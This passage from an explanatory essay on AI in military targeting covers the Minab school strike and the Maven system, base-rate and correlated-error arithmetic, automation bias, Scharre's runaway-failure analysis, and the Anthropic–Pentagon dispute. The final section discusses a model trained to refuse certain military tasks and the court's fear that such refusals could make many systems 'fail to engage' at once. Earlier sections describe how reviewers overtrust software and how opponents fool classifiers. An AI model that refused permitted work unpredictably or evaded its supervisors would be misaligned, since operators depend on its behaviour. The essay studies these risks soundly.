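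The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site beforehand. A current photograph or an internet search might have raised doubts, since the school had its own website, as Military Times notes.

Staff may also have had more direct warnings. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

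#### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's model Claude, helped planners rank the targets. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reported that it helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Neither report establishes that Claude or any other part of Maven first proposed the school.

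In March, more than 120 members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon has not answered publicly. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office a similar question, the office referred it to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

The clearest allegation about Maven is that it did not flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Some Central Command staff had relied on it to do so, officials told Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. According to a Bloomberg source, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies.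 This shows that the company considered such a check possible, though it isn't an admission that the earlier version should have included one.

The accounts from Bloomberg and CNN are hard to reconcile. If staff expected the software to warn them about old intelligence, repeated warnings should have made them stop. The warnings may have gone to different people, or planners may have trusted Maven but ignored the warnings because they were short of time. The unpublished report may show which happened.

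#### Would AI have caught the error?

Some former officials think more AI would have saved the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the analysts who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. They say the compound was probably on a list the military had built over decades, and that AI mainly helped with unknown or moving targets. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also considered new technology an unlikely cause.

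Albergotti argues that software could have compared old and new images or found the public information about the school. This is plausible, because the painted playground and new entrances were visible from above, and an automatic search is as thorough after several hundred targets as it is at the start. The Decoder describes a similar proposal to compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person.

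But nobody is known to have run the check that the claim describes. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would normally request a detailed computer comparison of the images only after noticing something odd, and staff working from old information had little reason to do so. Even a check run on every target would need to be tested for how many schools it missed, especially in countries whose schools look different from those in its training images.

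The officials' defence of AI also appeared in March, months before Bloomberg reported on the staff's reliance on Maven. The two findings are compatible, because people had failed to correct the record and some of them then trusted software to detect the failure.

#### A stale record rather than a learned shortcut

The DIA's record already listed the school building as military, and the planners used that entry. In the reported sequence of events, no model inferred from a misleading cue that the building was a barracks. The strike therefore does not appear to be a case of shortcut learning, which requires a learned rule, although it resembles one because an old association with a naval base outweighed plain signs of a playground.

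If the planners had used a printed list instead of Maven, they would have had the same wrong entry and could have sent the missiles to the same coordinates. If someone had corrected the entry, they would probably have avoided the strike even with the same software, since experts told Albergotti that the military would have removed a known school from the list. As far as anyone has reported, the strike resulted from the wrong entry, which retraining a model would not have corrected.

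The effect resembles distribution shift, because the site changed after analysts classified it. But the fix belonged in the target database, which needed a link to the analyst's note and a rule against attacking a site based on a seven-year-old image.

A shortcut could still have affected another part of the system. Maven ranked targets, and a learned ranking could have given a building a higher priority just because it stood near a naval base. Nobody has reported that this happened. To find out, investigators would need Maven's logs from the days before the strike, the inputs it used for the school, and a way to rerun the ranking with the school's record corrected or its distance from the base changed.

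## Why the same error costs more when decisions kill

A program that classifies birds and a program that looks for tanks can both rely on the image background and make mistakes equally often. The tank program's mistakes do more harm if someone acts on them with a weapon, and several features of war make them harder to prevent and to notice. This applies both to software that only recommends targets and to weapons that attack on their own.

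### Nobody can reverse a death

A doctor who wrongly sends a pneumonia patient home may still be able to treat her if she returns the next day. A commander has no such chance after a mistaken strike. A simple rule from decision theory shows how this should affect the standard of proof. Let p be the probability that a person is a lawful target, L the harm of killing someone who isn't one, and G the loss from sparing someone who is. Attacking has the lower expected cost only if

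(1 − p)L < pG, which means p > L / (L + G).

If attacking the wrong target would do as much harm as holding fire on a valid one, the commander needs to be more than 50% sure the target is valid before attacking. If it would do nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%, and at 99 times it is 99%. Holding fire often does little harm because the commander can attack later. If the target is about to kill other people, waiting can also lead to deaths, so the threshold is lower.

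The rule works only if p is accurate, and software can report far too much confidence, as the Air Force's experimental missile detector did.

### Real targets are rare

Suppose an army scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets. Its software detects 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These figures don't describe any real system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
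|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The software correctly classifies 99.9% of the people it scores, yet about 1,000 of the 1,100 people it flags are innocent. Raising the detection rate to 100% would identify only one more real target. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the flagged people to be real targets, and to about 1 in 90,000 for nine in ten to be.

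If the army instead scanned 500 people at a military camp, 100 of them targets, the same software would flag 99 targets and, on average, fewer than one other person. Widening the search from the camp to a whole province therefore makes each flag far less reliable, even if the software performs as it did in testing.

### Checks that share a cue fail together

Armies add further checks to remove false alarms. If two checks each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If both rest on the same cue, they fail on the same cases, so both fail in 10%. In general, for two checks with the same error rate e, the chance that both fail is

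e² + ρe(1 − e),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 5.5%. These numbers are also only an illustration.

In the population example, a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the software, would clear 900 of the 1,000 innocent people and approve 89 of the 99 targets. Slightly more than half of those approved would still be innocent. A reviewer who looked for the same cue as the software would approve all 1,000 innocent people.

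Engineers can't assume that checks will fail independently just because different people built them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software to decide whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile-defence problem. They ran each version on a million test cases, and the versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The reviews before the Minab strike may also have been prone to shared errors.

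### Every copy makes the same mistake

Soldiers with the same training still differ in what they notice, but copies of a network with the same weights give the same answer to the same image. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of scenes, all of which show farm vehicles on wet ground. A fleet of 1,000 drones running that detector could have a good average record and still misidentify almost every tractor in a district after rain.

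When drones run copies of the same model, engineers who find a fault can correct every drone with one update. But many drones may attack before anyone has investigated the first mistake and found the fault.

### Opponents change what they look like

Soldiers, unlike birds, study the classifiers used to identify them and look for ways to evade detection. Marines got past DARPA's detector by hiding under a cardboard box. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres laid on an aircraft's wings could make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise the aircraft.

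An enemy can also add a misleading cue. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle whose surface pattern led an image classifier to label it a rifle from almost every angle. An enemy could use the same idea to draw fire onto a civilian object, but might lack the detailed access to the classifier that the researchers had.

This contest harms civilians even if nobody targets them on purpose. Fighters who learn which cues the software uses can start to travel, dress or use their phones like their neighbours. If engineers retrain the software to detect the disguised fighters, it is likely to flag more of the neighbours as well.

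### The truth often never returns

A hospital can check a prediction against a later biopsy. After a strike, the attacker may have no access to the site, and the person best able to dispute the label may be dead. Suppose 30 of 100 strikes hit the wrong people and investigators confirm only six of those mistakes. The army's records would then show a success rate of 94% instead of 70%. Engineers who used those records as training data would train the next model to treat the other 24 mistaken targets as correct.

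If a militant whom the software missed attacks later, the army will notice, but it may record a wrongly flagged civilian as a militant. Commanders who therefore see more evidence of missed targets than of mistaken ones will tend to lower the threshold for attack.

### Reviewers trust the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task in which some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

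Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether one of the images showed an enemy and whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy dropped substantially. The participants were not trained soldiers and nobody's life was at risk, so the size of the effect may differ in a real operations room.

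Training and experience probably affect how much people rely on AI advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or a machine. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on a new targeting tool could therefore leave its users at the stage where they rely on it too much.

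Military crews have made fatal errors by trusting a machine too much. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had very little time to question the classification. The Patriot followed rules written by engineers, so the case is not evidence of a learned shortcut.

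### Scharre on runaway failure

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) asks how much damage a weapon can do after it starts to fail. He distinguishes three kinds of control. A semi-autonomous weapon needs a person's approval before each attack. A supervised autonomous weapon keeps attacking unless a person stops it. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can intervene in time.

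Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task and the surroundings are, and on how long correction takes. Suppose a faulty weapon attacks once every 30 seconds and its supervisor needs five minutes to notice and stop it. In that time it can make ten mistaken attacks, and ten copies with the same fault can make 100. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an alert operator could refuse the first attack, or at least stop after it.

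In the worst case Scharre describes, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others of its type do the same. He lists hacking, enemy manipulation, unexpected surroundings and ordinary software errors as possible causes. He argues that better testing can't remove the risk, because a complex system can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can test. If the system's parts also affect each other quickly, a small fault can spread before a person understands it.

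Scharre assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions and grants that it may then do better than a person. His argument therefore does not depend on machines making more mistakes than people. He worries about the rare failure that nobody interrupts. He also accepts that forces could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully in some settings, such as against military vehicles where no civilians are present.

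The argument is strong on how large an accident could be but weaker on how reliably a person would prevent it. The overtrust experiments suggest that an operator may approve repeated mistaken attacks. But requiring a person to approve each attack still slows the weapon down, which gives someone else time to notice the error.

### The case that software would save civilians

People also misidentify targets, especially when they are frightened or expect an attack. In July 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. More trust in the computer's data might have saved the passengers, which complicates the argument from the Patriot case that people trust machines too much.

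In August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for hours, mistook him for a bomber and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It also found that the people watching the video had missed a child visible at the site two minutes before the launch.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties, So Calling for a Ban Now Is Premature* (2015) that future robots could behave better than soldiers in combat. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it need not protect itself, it can hold fire until the evidence is clear. But he is describing robots that engineers have not yet built, and a lack of fear and anger would not stop a robot from attacking a farmer it mistook for a fighter.

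A more modest proposal is software that can warn about civilians or pause an attack but can't start one. It could search for children, ambulances or signs that a building has become a school. Maven's quick detection of the shepherd in the drone video suggests what such a tool might do. False alarms matter less for this kind of software because they usually only delay an attack. The main danger is that commanders will treat the absence of a warning as clearance, as some staff reportedly did with Maven before the Minab strike.

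### The comparison that would decide it

To choose between these arguments, researchers would need to test people alone, software alone, and people using the software on the same set of possible strikes. They would have to know the truth about each case and include unfamiliar terrain, time pressure, disguises and rare targets. They would then count the civilians each arrangement would have killed and the real targets it would have missed. They should also count total attacks, because a tool that halves the errors per strike but triples the number of strikes increases the harm.

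No public study seems to have made this comparison for strike decisions. The reported comparison between Maven and human analysts covers only object recognition.

The best related evidence comes from other fields. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and the combination tended to help when people alone did better than the AI alone. This is a reason to test the reviewer and the software together, since neither one's individual score predicts how well they will do as a pair.

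### What human review can do

Human review helps most against runaway failure, because the weapon has to wait for approval. It does little to prevent errors from a shared cue or overtrust if the reviewer sees only the software's conclusion. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, which would not be enough time to examine the evidence independently.

Armies could make the review more independent by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and work from a different source, such as a current photograph instead of phone records. Supervisors could also mix known errors into the queue and measure how many each reviewer catches. Without this test, they would know little about how many mistakes a reviewer would stop, even if a person signed off on every strike.

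US doctrine may be moving towards less review. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on unpublished targeting principles that the US military approved in April 2026. The principles say that a person currently initiates actions, and describe a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Scharre's terms, that is a change from semi-autonomous to supervised operation. The principles also acknowledge serious moral and legal problems with relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply describes present practice more than the future systems discussed in the principles.

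### Testing in realistic conditions

Realistic tests address distribution shift and enemy adaptation more directly than any other safeguard. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), calls for tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not ban fully autonomous weapons, but it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

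A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that text to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year afterward, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the 2023 directive as lacking specific testing protocols for AI.

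The directive also covers only weapons, whereas software such as Maven gives recommendations to people who then use ordinary weapons. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. This would close an important gap, since the base-rate problem and the shared cue are the same whether a drone or a person acts on the list of targets.

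To be 95% confident that a false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent cases with no false alarms. Thirty thousand frames from the same test range would not be independent, because they could all share the same background cue.

The Pentagon's oversight of its AI projects looks weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at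 an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody would learn that an opponent had changed its appearance or that accuracy had fallen in new terrain.

Project Agincourt, a newer Pentagon programme for autonomous weapons, will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises and combat are more realistic than a stored data set. But if the score counts destroyed targets and leaves out mistaken ones, the programme will, as with any incomplete objective, favour systems that score well even if they hit more of the wrong targets.

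### Limits on place, time and target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended in 2021 that states adopt new international rules banning autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and limiting the area, duration and scale of use. It also proposed that these weapons be used only where no civilians are present, under the supervision of someone who can intervene.

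These limits work even if nobody finds the shortcut. Suppose an area contains 40 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, and a detector finds 99% of the tanks but wrongly flags 10% of the civilian vehicles. Its false-alarm rate is 100 times the one in the population example, yet it produces about 40 correct detections and about one false alarm. A short mission also limits how far conditions can change and how long a faulty weapon can keep attacking.

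Keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians would make them less useful militarily. Few battlefields stay free of civilians, and an enemy can hide tanks in a town, where the weapons wouldn't be allowed to follow. Scharre's examples of acceptable use are close to the ICRC's, but he treats the risk as something for armed forces to weigh against the benefits, while the ICRC wants binding law. The ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons would mostly not cover software that recommends people as targets to a human commander.

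### Refusing to supply the model

A company can also refuse to let armed forces use its models for certain tasks. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From late 2025, the Pentagon demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical for defence, but wrote that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to improve their reliability.

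The Pentagon's objection was about who makes the decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government in a related case, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

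After the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority accepted the fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge argued that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that request was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

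The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions for the Pentagon were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means to enforce them, but the appeals court's majority wrote that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce them through training. Both descriptions could be partly true, since a company that can't control a model after delivery can still train it beforehand to refuse some tasks.

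The majority's fear resembles Scharre's. A trained refusal would also be the same in every copy, so many systems could stop working at once, possibly while soldiers depended on them. This risk is a reason to test for refusals before deployment, but it doesn't rebut Amodei's claim about reliability. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former security officials supported Anthropic and warned that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

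A company's refusal keeps only its own models out of weapons that have no human fail-safe. The Pentagon can still turn to another supplier, whose model may be no more reliable. Anthropic's limits also allowed Claude to be used in systems where people approve the targets, so they did not apply to the planning that led to the Minab strike.
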